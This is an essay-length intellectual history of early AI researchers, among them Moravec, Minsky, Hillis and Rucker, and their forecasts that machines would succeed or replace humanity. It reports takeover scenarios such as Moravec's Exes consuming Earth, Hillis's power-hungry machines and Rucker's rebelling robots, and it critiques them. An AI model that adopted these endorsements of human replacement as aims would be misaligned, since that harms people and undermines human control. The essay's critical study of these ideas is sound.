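In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), Moravec described how humanity's retirement would end. The Exes would turn more and more of space into computing machinery until their expansion reached Earth, and the robots guarding the planet would be "helpless" to stop it. Biological humans might continue as simulations, perhaps without noticing the change. He dated the retirement to around 2050 and the rise of the Exes to 2100 and beyond, so people would have a few pleasant generations before they were replaced.

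### Uploading and the pattern of a person

Moravec introduced uploading in his first essay as a possibility "for the egomaniacs among us". In the procedure he describes, a robot surgeon opens the skull of an awake patient, studies a clump of about 100 neurons, and writes a program that behaves the same way. It then wires the program in and gives the patient a button that switches between the real neurons and the simulated ones. If the patient presses it and notices no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump. By the end, the whole mind is running on a computer and the patient has never lost consciousness.

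The uploaded person could think a thousand times faster, travel by radio, and keep backup copies in case of accidents. This depends on a theory of what a person is. Moravec wrote that "the essence of you is an information packet", and in *Mind Children* he named the theory pattern-identity. On this view, you are the pattern and process going on in your head and body, and it doesn't matter what they are made of. He argued that the body already replaces most of its atoms over the years, and that nobody thinks this kills us.

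The button test shows that the program works, which Moravec had assumed at the start, but it doesn't show that the patient is still conscious. If the simulated neurons send the same signals as the real ones, the patient will say that nothing has changed, because speech depends on those signals. The patient would say this even if their experience were fading away.

Another difficulty is that copying a person's program would create, as Moravec accepted, "two thinking, feeling versions of you". He suggested that a traveller to the Moon could avoid this by leaving the original switched off until the trip was over, or could leave it running and merge the two sets of memories later. But a version about to be destroyed just after the copying might well object, even though its destruction should hardly matter if both versions are you.

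Moravec himself raised the most serious objection. In 1995 he wrote that an uploaded human would do badly among artificial minds, "like a deep-sea diver plodding through a troupe of acrobatic dolphins". Human minds need the illusion of a body, which takes computing power that their competitors can use for other things. To keep up, uploaded people would have to buy better mental parts from the AIs and replace their own piece by piece. The resulting mind would be "hardly human: it will have become an AI." If a person is a pattern, losing that pattern means losing the person, so uploading on these terms would still replace people, only more slowly.

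In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, an article for *The Guardian*, Spinney (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner party as recalled by an AI researcher who was there. The host told his guests that they were the last generation who would need to think about having biological children, since they could upload themselves instead.

### Why he called them children

Moravec used the language of parenthood from the beginning. He called robots the "progeny of our minds" in his first essay, and in 1978 he wrote that "our intellectual, but not genetic, progeny will inherit the universe."

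Moravec saw robots as humanity's children both because we would build them and because they would inherit our culture. In his view, humans have two inheritances, one in their genes and one in their culture. *Mind Children* describes learning as a faster kind of evolution, a point he repeated in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book. He argued that culture already accounts for most of the change in how people live, and that if machines carry it on, our line continues without our genes. The book's prologue, in lines reproduced on organism.earth, compares the machines of the 1980s to newborns that need "parental care and hovering attention". In it, Moravec also foresees a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which he says is not oblivion.

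Moravec thought this should comfort us because we are going to die anyway. He argued that whatever immortality we can hope for lies in our children and our culture, so "shouldn't we rejoice to see that culture become as robust as possible?" He also thought the machines would carry with them everything we consider important, including the information in our minds and genes, and could recreate a whole human community if there were ever a reason to.

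Not all reviewers were comforted. Brad Leithauser's *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of *Mind Children* in *The New Yorker*, observed that while other authors were documenting the loss of species, Moravec was predicting a new branch on the tree of life. Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, called his 1991 forecast a "horror scenario" of a society that would work very nicely without us. An online discussion piece, *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, objected that the machines wouldn't think or feel like humans because they would face different survival problems. It also raised a possibility that Moravec leaves out, that the machines exterminate us and then quickly die out themselves.

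When *Wired* asked Moravec about extinction in 1995, he replied that robots would be a continuation of us and wouldn't mean our extinction "any more than a new generation of children" means the extinction of their parents (Elon University preserves the answer). But children don't normally prevent everyone else from having children, so there are still people after one generation dies and another takes over. Extinction means that no later generation of humans exists, and Moravec assumed in his comparison that robots would fill that place.

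Moravec had good reason not to be loyal to DNA. Genes probably don't matter here, since adoptive parents share no special ones with their children and nobody thinks them less devoted. They pass on a way of life to someone who can enjoy it. So Moravec's comparison of robots to children depends on whether robots would share enough of our values, and whether they would have any experience at all.

Moravec thought transformed humans would mostly stay decent ("why choose to become a psychopath?") and that a good reputation would be very valuable to beings who live forever. But in the same essay he wrote that an Ex who falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and that this may be the routine fate of humans who leave Earth too late. He expected even the Exes' most basic principles to evolve by natural selection. They would keep whichever of our values helped them compete, and those might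 not include kindness to slower minds. Storing our culture wouldn't solve this problem, since the Exes could preserve it carefully and still treat us badly.

Moravec thought intelligent machines would have experiences of their own, whereas George Eliot's narrator had worried that machines would carry on everything people do with nobody there to enjoy it. He wrote that a robot which previews its own actions in simulation has "a kind of consciousness", and in *Robots That Rove* he predicted that intelligent robots would show recognisable emotions. He judged minds by their behaviour. In 1998 he wrote that engineers would be the last to admit that robots had minds, because they would see only the mechanism, and that a brain under a microscope doesn't look intelligent either.

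That is a fair reply to anyone who denies that a machine could ever have a mind, but it leaves open which machines have one. In 1995 Moravec spoke of the consciousness of a chess program, which he called "pure chess". If he meant this literally, then having experience is no great achievement, and it would be strange for a parent to rejoice in a universe full of such minds.

By June 1993 Moravec was also calling the machines "a worthy successor", a term that advocates of succession took up again in the 2020s. He wrote in the abstract of *The Age of Robots* that once robots can reason like humans, humanity will have produced such a successor or "transformed itself into something quite new", depending on your point of view. He left readers to choose between replacement and merger, and he didn't say what would make a successor worthy. The rest of the abstract is about speed and intelligence,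 and ends with machines turning "coarse physical nature" into "purposeful thought".

Moravec predicted, accepted and endorsed machine succession. He came close to making it an aim when he argued that slowing down would be suicidal, though he advised readers to join in. In 1998 he compared growing computer power to a flood that had already covered arithmetic and was now reaching chess. He thought it would cover the peaks, which stood for social interaction and manual skill, within another half century. He proposed that we "build Arks as that day nears, and adopt a seafaring life!"

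## Danny Hillis, Marvin Minsky and the MIT circle, 1979 to 1998

While Hans Moravec was arguing in Pittsburgh for robots as humanity's heirs, several researchers at MIT were telling interviewers that thinking machines would be the next great step in the history of life. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist there, ranked the appearance of artificial intelligence as equal in importance to the creation of the universe and the appearance of life.

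Pamela McCorduck recorded this view in *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of AI, as did the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle in *The Second Self* (1984), a study of how people think about computers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil quotes Fredkin at length in *Turing's Prophecy* (2001), a talk from 1995, but with many cuts and no source. In that version, Fredkin says he is glad to be human and likes people in general, "but they're only human." He doesn't feel bad that machines already dig ditches and lift loads better than people do. He thinks intellectuals now face the same competition and needn't feel threatened, because it is far-fetched to suppose we have to be the best in the universe.

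A crane can lift more than anyone on a building site, but people still decide what to build because they do the thinking. A machine that outthinks them might well influence that decision. Fredkin also mentioned John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam hammer, but the example isn't reassuring because John Henry died after winning.

Wolfram says in *Programmer of the Universe* that Fredkin started programming in 1956, called himself the world's best programmer, and became convinced that he should be able to write a program for the universe. Someone who sees physics, life and thought as kinds of information processing has a reason to put the beginnings of all three on one list. But an important event can still be a bad one, like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. In the remarks Kurzweil quotes, Fredkin accepts that machines will surpass us but doesn't mention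 what happens to people afterwards.

### The last generation to die

The writer Grant Fjermedal stayed at Carnegie Mellon in February 1985, then visited MIT, Stanford and laboratories in Japan to interview researchers for his book *The Tomorrow Makers* (1986). According to a reader's review, the people he met included Minsky, Hillis and Gerald Sussman, an MIT professor who had co-written a well-known programming textbook. In a passage that Arjay Books quotes, Fjermedal wrote that he was surprised by how many researchers believed in downloading, his word for uploading, and that they disagreed only about when it would happen. Some thought it was generations away, while others thought it was so close that "private passions never to die" seemed to drive their work.

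Sussman told Fjermedal that a machine can last forever and that "you can always make backups" if it doesn't, Hirsh (1987) reported in *Computerized immortality*, an Associated Press story. But Sussman was afraid that he belonged to the last generation that would die, although some of his students might survive a little longer.

In the remarks that Hirsh reports, Sussman regretted that he would die but said nothing about the future of the species. Commentators have often conflated the wish for immortality with the wish for successors, although someone who never dies doesn't need an heir. In *The Religion of Technology*, the historian David Noble argued that the hope of personal immortality had often inspired AI research, and The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* lists Fredkin, Minsky, Hillis and Moravec among his examples. Noble's description fits Sussman's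 remarks well, but not Fredkin's remarks about the three great events, which have nothing to do with living forever.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, told Hirsh that little stood in the way of intelligent machines but that moving an existing mind into one was a different problem. He said researchers might create intelligence without capturing the biological circumstances that had made a particular mind. His doubts show that Fjermedal was wrong to say that researchers disagreed only about the date. If Newell was right, people who accept machine succession because they plan to join the machines may be unable to do so.

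The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled a 1993 talk in which Pattie Maes, who had once worked for him, made fun of predictions about when people would download their minds into machines. For the talk, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", given at the Ars Electronica festival, Maes collected as many public predictions as she could find and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. Brooks said the years matched in every case. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints his account.

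The statements in Hirsh's story don't fit this pattern. Sussman thought he would die too soon. Moravec, who was 39, thought the methods would become plausible in 50 to 100 years, when he would be at least 89. Maes may have used other statements by the two men or left both men out. Wishful thinking probably affected some of the dates, but it can't explain why anyone would welcome successors that arrive after their death.

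Fjermedal told Hirsh that people at all the major AI and robotics centres in the United States and Japan took Moravec's ideas seriously. He based this on visits to the centres, but he also devoted his first five chapters to Moravec's group, and people may have taken the ideas seriously without liking them. The reader's review adds that professors tended to hedge, while their students were sure that the ideas would be realised and that they would do it themselves. Publishers Weekly's short trade review, *The Tomorrow Makers* (1986), leaves open whether such robots are a promise or a threat.

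### A machine that would be proud of us

Danny Hillis founded a company to build a thinking machine and ran it for more than ten years. He was born in 1956 and spent part of his childhood in central and east Africa, where his father studied hepatitis outbreaks. Goertzel (2001), in *Danny Hillis, Pragmatic Visionary*, reports that Hillis's favourite biological experiment was growing frog heart cells in a test tube and keeping them beating. It amazed him that a uniform mass of cells could coordinate itself. As a student at MIT, he lived in Minsky's basement while Minsky was writing *The Society of Mind*, which explains the mind as many small processes, none of them intelligent on its own. Minsky let him read the new pages every day.

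Hillis told that story in MIT Technology Review's 2006 interview *Thinking Machines*, which also gives the motto of his company of the same name, "building a machine that will be proud of us". Parents usually hope to be proud of their children, but in the motto the machine judges the people who built it. It was probably half a joke, but it fits what Hillis later wrote about successors.

Hillis started with the practical problem that ordinary computers of the time slowed down as they had more facts to search, because they did one thing at a time. People who know more about a subject, by contrast, usually think faster about it. Hillis reasoned that the brain manages this with very slow parts because a huge number of them work at once. His Connection Machine therefore had up to 64,000 simple processors. They all received the same instruction, each applied it to its own piece of data, and a network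 combined the results.

Many computer scientists believed such machines could never work well, because steps that have to wait for other steps limit how much time the extra processors can save. In a 2016 interview with Tamiko Thiel, who had designed the machine's appearance, Hillis said he was sure the sceptics were wrong because he knew that brains work (Thiel (2016), *Danny Hillis interview*).

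Hillis also tried to estimate how much a thinking machine would need to know. *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (Hillis, 1988) starts from experiments on memorising nonsense syllables, which suggested that people commit fewer than 100 bits (yes-or-no choices) a second to long-term memory. A twenty-year-old who had learned at that rate for sixteen hours a day and forgotten nothing would know fewer than 50 billion bits. Hillis knew of no evidence that people really store more than a few bits a second, so he settled on about a billion bits, give or take a factor of a hundred.

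Hillis estimated that what a person learns amounts to a billion bits, which would fit on a reel of magnetic tape. He wrote that this encouraged him as a builder of thinking machines and distressed him "as a human with an ego". Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory is hundreds of thousands of times larger, mainly because he was estimating what the brain could hold, not what a person learns. Hillis's figure also leaves out everything people are born with, which may be the harder part to build.

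The same essay contains a parable about the origin of human intelligence. Some apes liked to copy each other's calls, and Hillis asks readers to think of these "songs" as a loose form of life, since they spread from ape to ape and competed for singers. The songs were parasites at first. Then some became linked to particular moods or activities, so an ape who listened could learn that another had found food. This favored apes with better memories and songs worth remembering, and humans are the resulting partnership of ape and song. Hillis asks readers to take this as a story, not a theory, but it shows how he thought a successor could arise, with two older kinds of being coming to depend on each other and neither dying out.

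### Breeding programs

By the 1990s Hillis no longer expected engineers to design a mind piece by piece, which he said was possible in principle but would take three hundred years. He made the remark in a chapter of John Brockman's book *The Third Culture*. The online magazine Edge published the chapter as *Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves* (Hillis, 1996). Engineers divide a complicated job into parts for different teams, but Hillis doubted that the brain has such tidy parts. Evolution had produced minds without design, so he proposed to run evolution inside a computer.

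Hillis wanted a program that put words into alphabetical order, so he generated a hundred million random sequences of instructions and ran them all. Almost all were useless, but a few happened to put two words in the right order. The computer kept the best tenth, deleted the rest, and let the survivors "reproduce" by exchanging pieces of code, with occasional random changes. Each generation took a few milliseconds. After many thousands of generations, Hillis had a program that sorted perfectly, although he couldn't work out how it did so.

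In his best-known experiment, published in 1990, Hillis bred sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers at two positions in a row if they are in the wrong order. The full list must sort the row whatever order it starts in, using as few comparisons as possible. For rows of sixteen numbers, the best human design, from 1969, needed 60.

Hillis's first runs got stuck at networks of 65 comparisons. He then let the test cases evolve too. A row of numbers scored well if the networks failed to sort it, so the tests behaved like parasites. If most of the networks shared a flaw, tests that exposed it multiplied, and the networks had to change. With the parasites, evolution found a network of 61 comparisons.

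The result was impressive, but Hillis had given every network the same first 32 comparisons, a pattern that most of the best human designs share, so only the rest had to evolve. The resulting network was still one comparison longer than the human record. The experiment showed that blind selection can come close to expert design on a small problem with a clear test, but nobody has an equally clear test for a mind.

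Hillis didn't think people should worry about relying on programs they can't understand, even to fly an airplane. He argued that passengers already trust human pilots, whose brains come from a similar process and are no easier to understand. He trusted the pilot more than the airplane, which many very smart engineers had designed. His comparison leaves out a good reason for trusting pilots, which is that they also want to arrive safely.

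Thinking Machines broke up in 1994 without having built an intelligent machine. Hillis admitted that the company got distracted by selling fast computers to scientists. He told Thiel in 2016 that neural networks, programs that learn from examples through many simple connected units, had needed computers thousands of times faster than his. By then people could run them on graphics chips, which he called little Connection Machines. He was right about parallel computing, but the learning methods that succeeded mostly adjusted connections to reduce errors instead of breeding programs at random. They still had the features he cared about: people specified the goal and not the method, and couldn't fully explain the result.

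### "Something coming after us"

Hillis thought his work on evolution was part of a much longer story. He told that story in the *Third Culture* chapter and again in a short 1998 *Wired* essay, which the Long Now Foundation reprints.

The essay begins with puddles of chemical soup on a sterile planet. Small drops of oil formed in them, and the drops that were better at absorbing chemicals and dividing left more descendants. Some of these early cells began storing their recipes in DNA, so later generations could build on what earlier ones had found. Cells then began exchanging chemical signals and formed communities that lived or died together. These communities became animals and plants. Animals developed nerves, which let one creature learn in its lifetime what had previously taken many deaths to learn. Finally, people connected their brains through language.

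Hillis saw the same thing happen at each level. Simple units start to communicate, they come to depend on one another, and then the group develops a special part that does nothing but handle information. DNA does this for the cell and nerves do it for the body. He thought telephones, computers and CD-ROMs were starting to do it for society. He also thought that each stage had been quicker than the last:

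| Stage | Time it took, according to Hillis |
|---|---|
| Cells with a genetic code | A billion years |
| Organisms made of many cells | Another billion years |
| Nerves and brains | A few hundred million years |
| Later steps, including language | Less than a million years |
| The most recent technology | A few decades |

He attributed the speed to feedback. People use computers to design faster computers, which help them design the next ones faster still. He concluded that humans are not "evolution's ultimate product" and that "there's something coming after us".

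The acceleration is less regular than it looks in the table. Life appeared within about a billion years of the Earth's formation, but the next stage, animals, took roughly another three billion. The later stages also depend on what Hillis chose to count, and almost any list of milestones will bunch up towards the present because people remember recent inventions in more detail than ancient ones. His argument about feedback is better, and it doesn't depend on the table. But it supports only the claim that computers will improve quickly, not any claim about what they will do to us.

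Hillis called thinking machines the next step in the chain, but he was less certain that machines would replace us than some quotations from these pieces suggest. Near the end of the chapter, he tried to say what was about to happen. "Maybe it's the creation of intelligent machines," he said, or maybe telecommunications would merge people into "a global organism". The 1998 essay doesn't settle the question either. Its successor sounds more like a society than a robot, because most of the essay describes people becoming more closely connected.

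Hillis's comparisons also suggest a merger. He said that we are like amoebas at the point when single cells were turning into multicellular organisms, and that we can't understand what we are creating. The cells that formed the first animals became part of something larger rather than dying out. In the 1998 essay he compared us to a caterpillar that can't comprehend turning into a butterfly, which is the same animal at a later stage.

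A global organism could still be bad for the people who make it up. Hillis wrote that the cells in a body "are no longer out for themselves", and bodies routinely kill cells they no longer need. A global organism might treat people the same way. If we survived only as its cells, with no say over what it did, we would still have been replaced.

In the chapter he called the prospect "both frightening and exciting". Two years later he wrote of the successor, "I imagine it is something wonderful", which is the closest he came to endorsing succession. But he could only imagine this, because he had also said that we may never be able to comprehend the successor, which would make it hard to know whether it was wonderful. He forecast succession with confidence and mostly liked the idea. He also worked to build a thinking machine and wanted to finish it in his lifetime, but he never made ending human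 control a purpose of that work.

### Minsky's heirs

In the words that worried Arthur C. Clarke, Marvin Minsky had left open whether people would want to control intelligent machines. In October 1994 *Scientific American* published his answer, Minsky (1994), *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*

The essay is mostly about the defects of human beings. Minsky observed that medicine had greatly raised average lifespan, but almost nobody lived past about 115. He blamed natural selection, which favours genes that help animals leave descendants and does little to keep parents alive once their young can manage alone. He described an octopus that stops eating after it spawns and starves to death, though it lives twice as long if someone removes a certain gland. He argued that curing each disease wouldn't be enough, because cells make random mistakes in so many ways that no simple repair system could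 correct them all. The body also has no master plan that lists which cells belong where, he wrote.

Minsky's solution was to replace the body's parts. He wrote that a heart is only a clever pump, and that muscles and bones are motors and beams. Brains are different, because someone who exchanged their brain for another would lose the knowledge and processes that made them who they were, so people would have to copy the brain's functions. Minsky thought they could do this without copying every detail, because the larger systems in living things have evolved to be unaffected by most of what happens in their smaller parts. This is a reasonable reply to Newell, but nobody knew which details could safely be left out.

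The manufacturing would depend on nanotechnology, which means building things atom by atom. A brain has trillions of parts, but Minsky calculated that a million construction machines, each making a thousand parts a second, could build a trillion parts in minutes (about seventeen). Getting a million machines wouldn't be hard if each could copy itself in a week, since one machine would become a billion in less than a year.

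Minsky also thought human wisdom had reached a limit. He doubted that Einstein was a better scientist than Archimedes, or that any recent playwright had topped Shakespeare. Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, had reviewed many memory experiments and found that nobody kept learning faster than about 2 bits a second. At that rate, learning the complete works of Shakespeare would take at least four years, and a hundred years of study would add up to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky wanted to attach extra machinery to the brain and eventually replace all of it. He thought artificial minds could run a million times faster than ours, so half a minute would feel like a year to them.

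Minsky wrote, "Needless to say, in doing so, we'll be making ourselves into machines." He asked whether this meant that machines would replace us, and said it didn't make much sense to think in terms of "us" and "them". He preferred Moravec's term "mind-children".

For most of the essay, Minsky describes a merger, in which we replace our own parts one at a time. But a child is a separate person, who inherits the Earth only after its parents are gone. By the section on ethics, Minsky is treating mind-children as separate people, asking how many we should produce, what they should know, and who should decide what they are like. By calling our successors "children", he can promise readers both that they will live for centuries and that someone better will take their place.

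In the same section he complained that traditional ethics treats individuals as though they were the only things of value, and said we should also consider the rights of larger beings such as cultures and sciences. This view makes replacement easier to accept, because if science matters most, it can continue without humans as long as someone else is doing it.

Minsky informally polled several audiences about these ideas. At least three quarters seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They asked whether living five hundred years would be boring, and what they would do if they outlived all their friends. His scientist friends had few such worries, because there was so much they wanted to find out. He doesn't say how many people he polled or exactly what he asked, so the polls are weak evidence of public opinion, but they do suggest that his friends were more enthusiastic about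 the plan than his audiences were. Minsky found it "rather worrisome" that so many people were resigned to dying, and wondered whether people with so little to lose might be dangerous.

In the last paragraph, he answers the question in the title: "Yes, but they will be our children." He wrote that we owe our minds to all the creatures that ever lived and died in the struggle called evolution, and that "our job" is to make sure their work does not end in meaningless waste.

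Minsky forecast machine succession in this essay and clearly endorsed it. By calling it a job, he also made it an aim, which very few of the early AI community did in print. But his reason for taking the job isn't a good one. The creatures that died in the struggle weren't working towards anything, let alone robots, and we can't disappoint them. Even if we owed them something, ordinary human children could carry on the work too.

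### Whether what comes next is better

Minsky wrote that people had seen themselves as a final product of evolution, "but our evolution has not ceased." Hillis said it was haughty to think that we are the end product. They were right, but it doesn't follow that the next stage will be an improvement, since evolution has also produced well-adapted parasites such as tapeworms. The same objection applies to Robert Jastrow's history of brains.

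Minsky's own essay gives ample evidence that evolution does not serve our interests. It gave us short lives and slow brains, and it left the octopus to starve. He therefore couldn't rely on evolution to choose our successors, and instead proposed an "unnatural selection" that follows explicit plans and goals. That might well produce something better if the goals are good and the plans work. But we should then judge the plans, and he offers hardly any. He asks who should decide what mind-children are like, but doesn't answer.

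In Hillis's sorting experiments, too, what counted as improvement depended on the criterion for selection. The networks got better at sorting because he scored them on it and deleted the failures, while the parasites got better at making the networks fail. In natural evolution, the only criterion is whether an organism leaves descendants. A machine successor that won by that criterion could be wise and kind, but it could also be a very intelligent parasite.

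Hillis did not assume that more intelligent successors would be better ones. In 2016 he told Thiel that he didn't see "any guarantee that something smarter would be better", and asked in whose eyes it would be better. He mentioned *Brave New World*, in which people from the past and people from the future are appalled by each other's worlds. If every society prefers itself, and only the successors remain to judge the change, their approval is very weak evidence that it was for the better.

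Hillis believed in slow moral progress. He thought that only optimism made him expect machines to continue it, but he offered one possible reason, his hope that things in tune with the truth last longer than things that go against it. This is probably right about beliefs, and machines that understand the world should outlast machines that don't. But knowing the truth makes anyone more effective, whatever they want, including burglars who know when the owners of a house are on holiday.

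### Hillis in 2015 and 2019

In *I Think, Therefore AI*, a short piece for Edge, Hillis (2015) wrote that thinking machines would be ambitious, hungry for power and powerful enough to hurt us, and that they wouldn't always act in our interests. He still expected them to outlive us, as our biological children do, and he now said that they "need to surpass us too". But he said this requires "designing into them the values that make us human", which he called a hard design problem.

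This endorsement is stronger than the one from 1998, but it comes with a condition that is hard to reconcile with his earlier work. In the 1990s Hillis argued that nobody could engineer a mind and that we would have to breed one, and he admitted that he couldn't explain how even his bred sorting program worked. It isn't clear how anyone would design human values into a machine like that, or check whether they were there.

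In *Emergences* (Hillis, 2019), a discussion with other scientists, Hillis returned to the choice he had left open in *The Third Culture*. He said that the next level of organisation was probably already appearing, and that people failed to notice it because they were looking for a golem, an artificial person. He thought artificial persons were possible, but he expected hybrids of people and technology to come first, and gave corporations and nation states as examples. These are in some ways far more powerful than any individual, and they develop goals that their founders, owners and customers never chose.

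Hillis thought computers were making this worse. An employee used to be able to ignore a company rule that was unkind or made no sense. Once computers enforce the rule, the employee can't help you even if they want to. He argued that nobody can fully control such an organisation, because a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the discussion, was less worried. She pointed out that people had on average become healthier and safer since industrial corporations and modern states appeared, so goals that nobody chose don't have to be bad for us. Hillis replied that it depended on the balance of power. He said people still had some influence and the future wasn't necessarily horrifying, but technology had lately helped large corporations more than individuals.

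In 1998 Hillis had imagined something wonderful, which so far had turned out to look a lot like Google. He suggested that people worried about superintelligent machines should first work out how to build rules of good behaviour into corporations, which "ought to be an easier job."

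## Rudy Rucker and the artificial life researchers, 1982 to 1998

Danny Hillis bred programs because he doubted that anyone could design a mind. Rudy Rucker, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had already applied the same idea to robots. In his novel *Software* (1982), robots on the Moon build their own offspring and evolve until they are as intelligent as people. In 1987 he went to the first workshop on artificial life and found scientists trying to make things that would actually reproduce and evolve.

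Rucker wrote *Software* in 1979 and 1980, years before he taught computer science or worked as a programmer. In 1986, as he tells it in *Collected Essays* (2012), he was an unemployed writer in Virginia, getting deeper into debt, when San Jose State University hired him to teach mathematics and computer science. He knew so little about programming that he sat in on a colleague's class, wrote down everything the man said, and taught it to his own students in the next period. From 1988 to 1992 he also worked at Autodesk, a maker of design software, where his title was Mathenaut and he wrote programs that displayed chaos and simulated life.

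### Robots that build their own children

Samuel Butler had thought that machines would depend on people until people gave them a way to reproduce. Rucker saw no logical obstacle to machines reproducing. A robot can follow a blueprint, which serves the same purpose as genes, to build a second robot, and then give the second robot a copy so that it can do the same.

In *Software*, people send robots to the Moon, where the robots set up factories to make parts. They have to compete for the parts, so a robot that does badly leaves no offspring. Two robots often pool their parts to build a child, whose program combines pieces of both of theirs. Rucker (1996) explains in *Gnarly Rantings about the Hacker and the Ants* that cosmic rays cause mutations by flipping an occasional bit in a robot's program. The resulting robots call themselves boppers and soon rebel against human rule.

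The novel also has a version of uploading, in which a gang of androids extracts a man's mind by eating his brain. Hans Moravec's version is gentler and uses a robot surgeon.

In *Wetware* (1988) the boppers learn genetic engineering and write their own designs into fertilised human eggs, which they grow to adult size in less than a month. Rucker said in *All the Interviews* that the point was equality. People had built robots, so now robots would build people, and he wanted to break down any "human-chauvinistic idea that we're better." At the end of *Wetware* the humans exterminate the boppers with a mould that ruins their chips, and in the next book a new kind of artificial creature gets American citizenship. Rucker's stated aim of equality and the boppers' defeat both count against reading these novels as hopes for machine succession.

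Rucker based Cobb Anderson, the inventor of the boppers, on his own father, who had heart surgery shortly before Rucker began *Software*. Rucker said that one of the main themes of the series is how a father and son come to terms with each other. Moravec used parenthood to argue for accepting robots, whereas Rucker seems to have been writing more about parenthood itself.

Rucker was serious about the possibility that robots could evolve, whatever he felt about the plot. He also set out the idea in *Infinity and the Mind* (1982), a popular book on mathematics, in a section called "Towards Robot Consciousness".

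### The Great Work

Rucker sounds most like a man with a mission in a passage whose speaker arrives in Silicon Valley and comes to feel that everyone there is working on "the Great Work of bringing truly intelligent robots into existence." The speaker knows that some programmers would be satisfied with a perfect way for people to communicate through computers, but he wants something more concrete, "a new form of life" in machines that we can see moving around. An earlier passage traces the phrase to the Middle Ages, when the Great Work was building cathedrals.

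The speaker here is probably not Rucker but Jerzy Rugby, who narrates his novel *The Hacker and the Ants* (1994) and programs robots for a living. The passage appears under Rucker's name in *Gnarly Rantings*, which mixes a 1992 magazine column with excerpts from the novel, and it is hard to tell where one stops and the other starts. However, the passage follows a note that an excerpt is continuing, and it comes directly before lines comparing programming to building a cathedral out of toothpicks, which Rucker elsewhere credits to the novel.

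Jerzy closely resembles Rucker, who has published a table of the characters who stand in for him at different periods of his life. Jerzy represents him from 1986 to 1992. In a 1983 manifesto, Rucker argued that novelists should write about themselves and people they know, make the hero as neurotic as the writer, and let the characters get out of control. A character written this way will share many of the writer's enthusiasms but may go further than the writer would.

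Rucker also used the phrase "the Great Work" in his own voice, in the essay "Welcome to Silicon Valley" (1988). He calls it "some kind of noble overarching all-encompassing quest" but never says what the quest is for. The people he had just described were showing off a new chip, a superconductor, flashing jewellery and an electronic lock for a Corvette. Only Jerzy defines the Great Work as building intelligent robots, and even he wants to add a form of life and doesn't call for it to replace an existing one.

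The workshop on artificial life took place at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and in the same essay Rucker wondered uneasily why the government was interested. He comforted himself that he would trust the living robots of the future "to get free", as the boppers do. He was more afraid of the robots' owners than of robots escaping them, which is what most people who worry about intelligent machines fear. He was at least partly joking, but he was also accepting a loss of human control that he could have treated as a problem.

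### The torch

A much stronger statement is attributed to Rucker, that humanity's destiny is to "pass the torch of life and intelligence on to the computer." If he wrote it, he endorsed succession as well as forecasting it, because "pass the torch" implies approval. But no essay, interview or novel containing the words has been found. A source may still turn up, since Rucker has published a great deal and his collected interviews run to 540 questions. If the source is a novel, the speaker may be a robot, and the line may not express Rucker's own view.

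The closest statement he verifiably published is weaker. In 1994 *Wired* sent him to two Intel and AMD chip factories near San Jose and published his report as "Robot Obstetric Wards". He was amazed that such complicated factories worked at all. He thought nobody could have designed one from scratch, and that they must have evolved step by step from simpler ones. He concluded that they were a kind of synthetic biology "in which planet Earth's next great species may arise."

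This forecast is hedged with "may", and the rest of the article gives it mixed support. Rucker was delighted to find a small robot arm dipping chips in acid, because it fitted his idea that robots would one day reproduce in such places. But the factories were full of people working twelve-hour shifts. They wore hoods, masks and two pairs of gloves, since a single speck of dust from a human body can ruin a chip. He wrote that robotics was in a "prehistoric state" and that there was no hope of automating the place fully. Butler had compared the people who make machines to the bees that flowers need to reproduce, and in 1994 chips still depended on people in that way.

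The visit didn't make Rucker want machines to take over from humans, either. Afterward he was "grateful and glad" to be back in the dirty real world, and he didn't feel like switching on a computer for several days.

### Rucker and the singularity

By the 2000s, people who expected machines to overtake humans usually talked about the singularity, a point at which technology improves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. Rucker had mocked the idea, but io9's *Kiss My Singularity, Says Author Rudy Rucker*, a short news item about his novel *Postsingular*, reports that he became a believer after reading Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. The reason he gave, though, was that Stross had shown him how many stories a writer could get out of it. He was still annoyed that Ray Kurzweil had written a best-seller on the subject.

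It is therefore too strong to call Rucker a believer. In an April 2007 talk in Amsterdam, which he reprinted as "Psipunk", he said that most thinkers get the singularity "absolutely wrong" because they expect the world to become ever more digital. He thought chips would become obsolete, as steam engines did. He imagined replacing them with the computation that already goes on in natural objects, and for the purposes of fiction he gave minds to stones and streams. He also said in the talk that he worried less about personal immortality than he used to. In 2008 he wrote that computers are "dead and boring compared to our fellow humans."

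Someone who holds this view is unlikely to want computers to succeed humanity. But it is not a recantation, because nothing Rucker is known to have written earlier committed him to humanity's replacement.

### Langton and the study of possible life

Rucker wrote that the Los Alamos workshop was the first academic conference where he had ever felt comfortable. Christopher Langton, the computer scientist who organised it, defined artificial life as the study of "man-made systems that exhibit behaviors characteristic of natural living systems." Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, quoted this definition in *Artificial Life* (1990). They explained that making other kinds of life would help biologists learn which features every living thing must have and which are accidents of life on Earth. Biologists can't tell from the one example they have, since everything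 alive on Earth uses the same machinery of DNA and proteins.

That programme does not require the new forms of life to be clever, let alone to take over. Langton's best-known creation is a loop in a cellular automaton, a grid of squares in which each square keeps changing its state according to a fixed rule about its neighbours. Signals travel round the loop and make a short arm grow. The arm bends back until it closes into a second loop, which starts growing its own arm. After many generations the loops form a colony, with live ones round the edge and dead ones in the middle, much like a coral.

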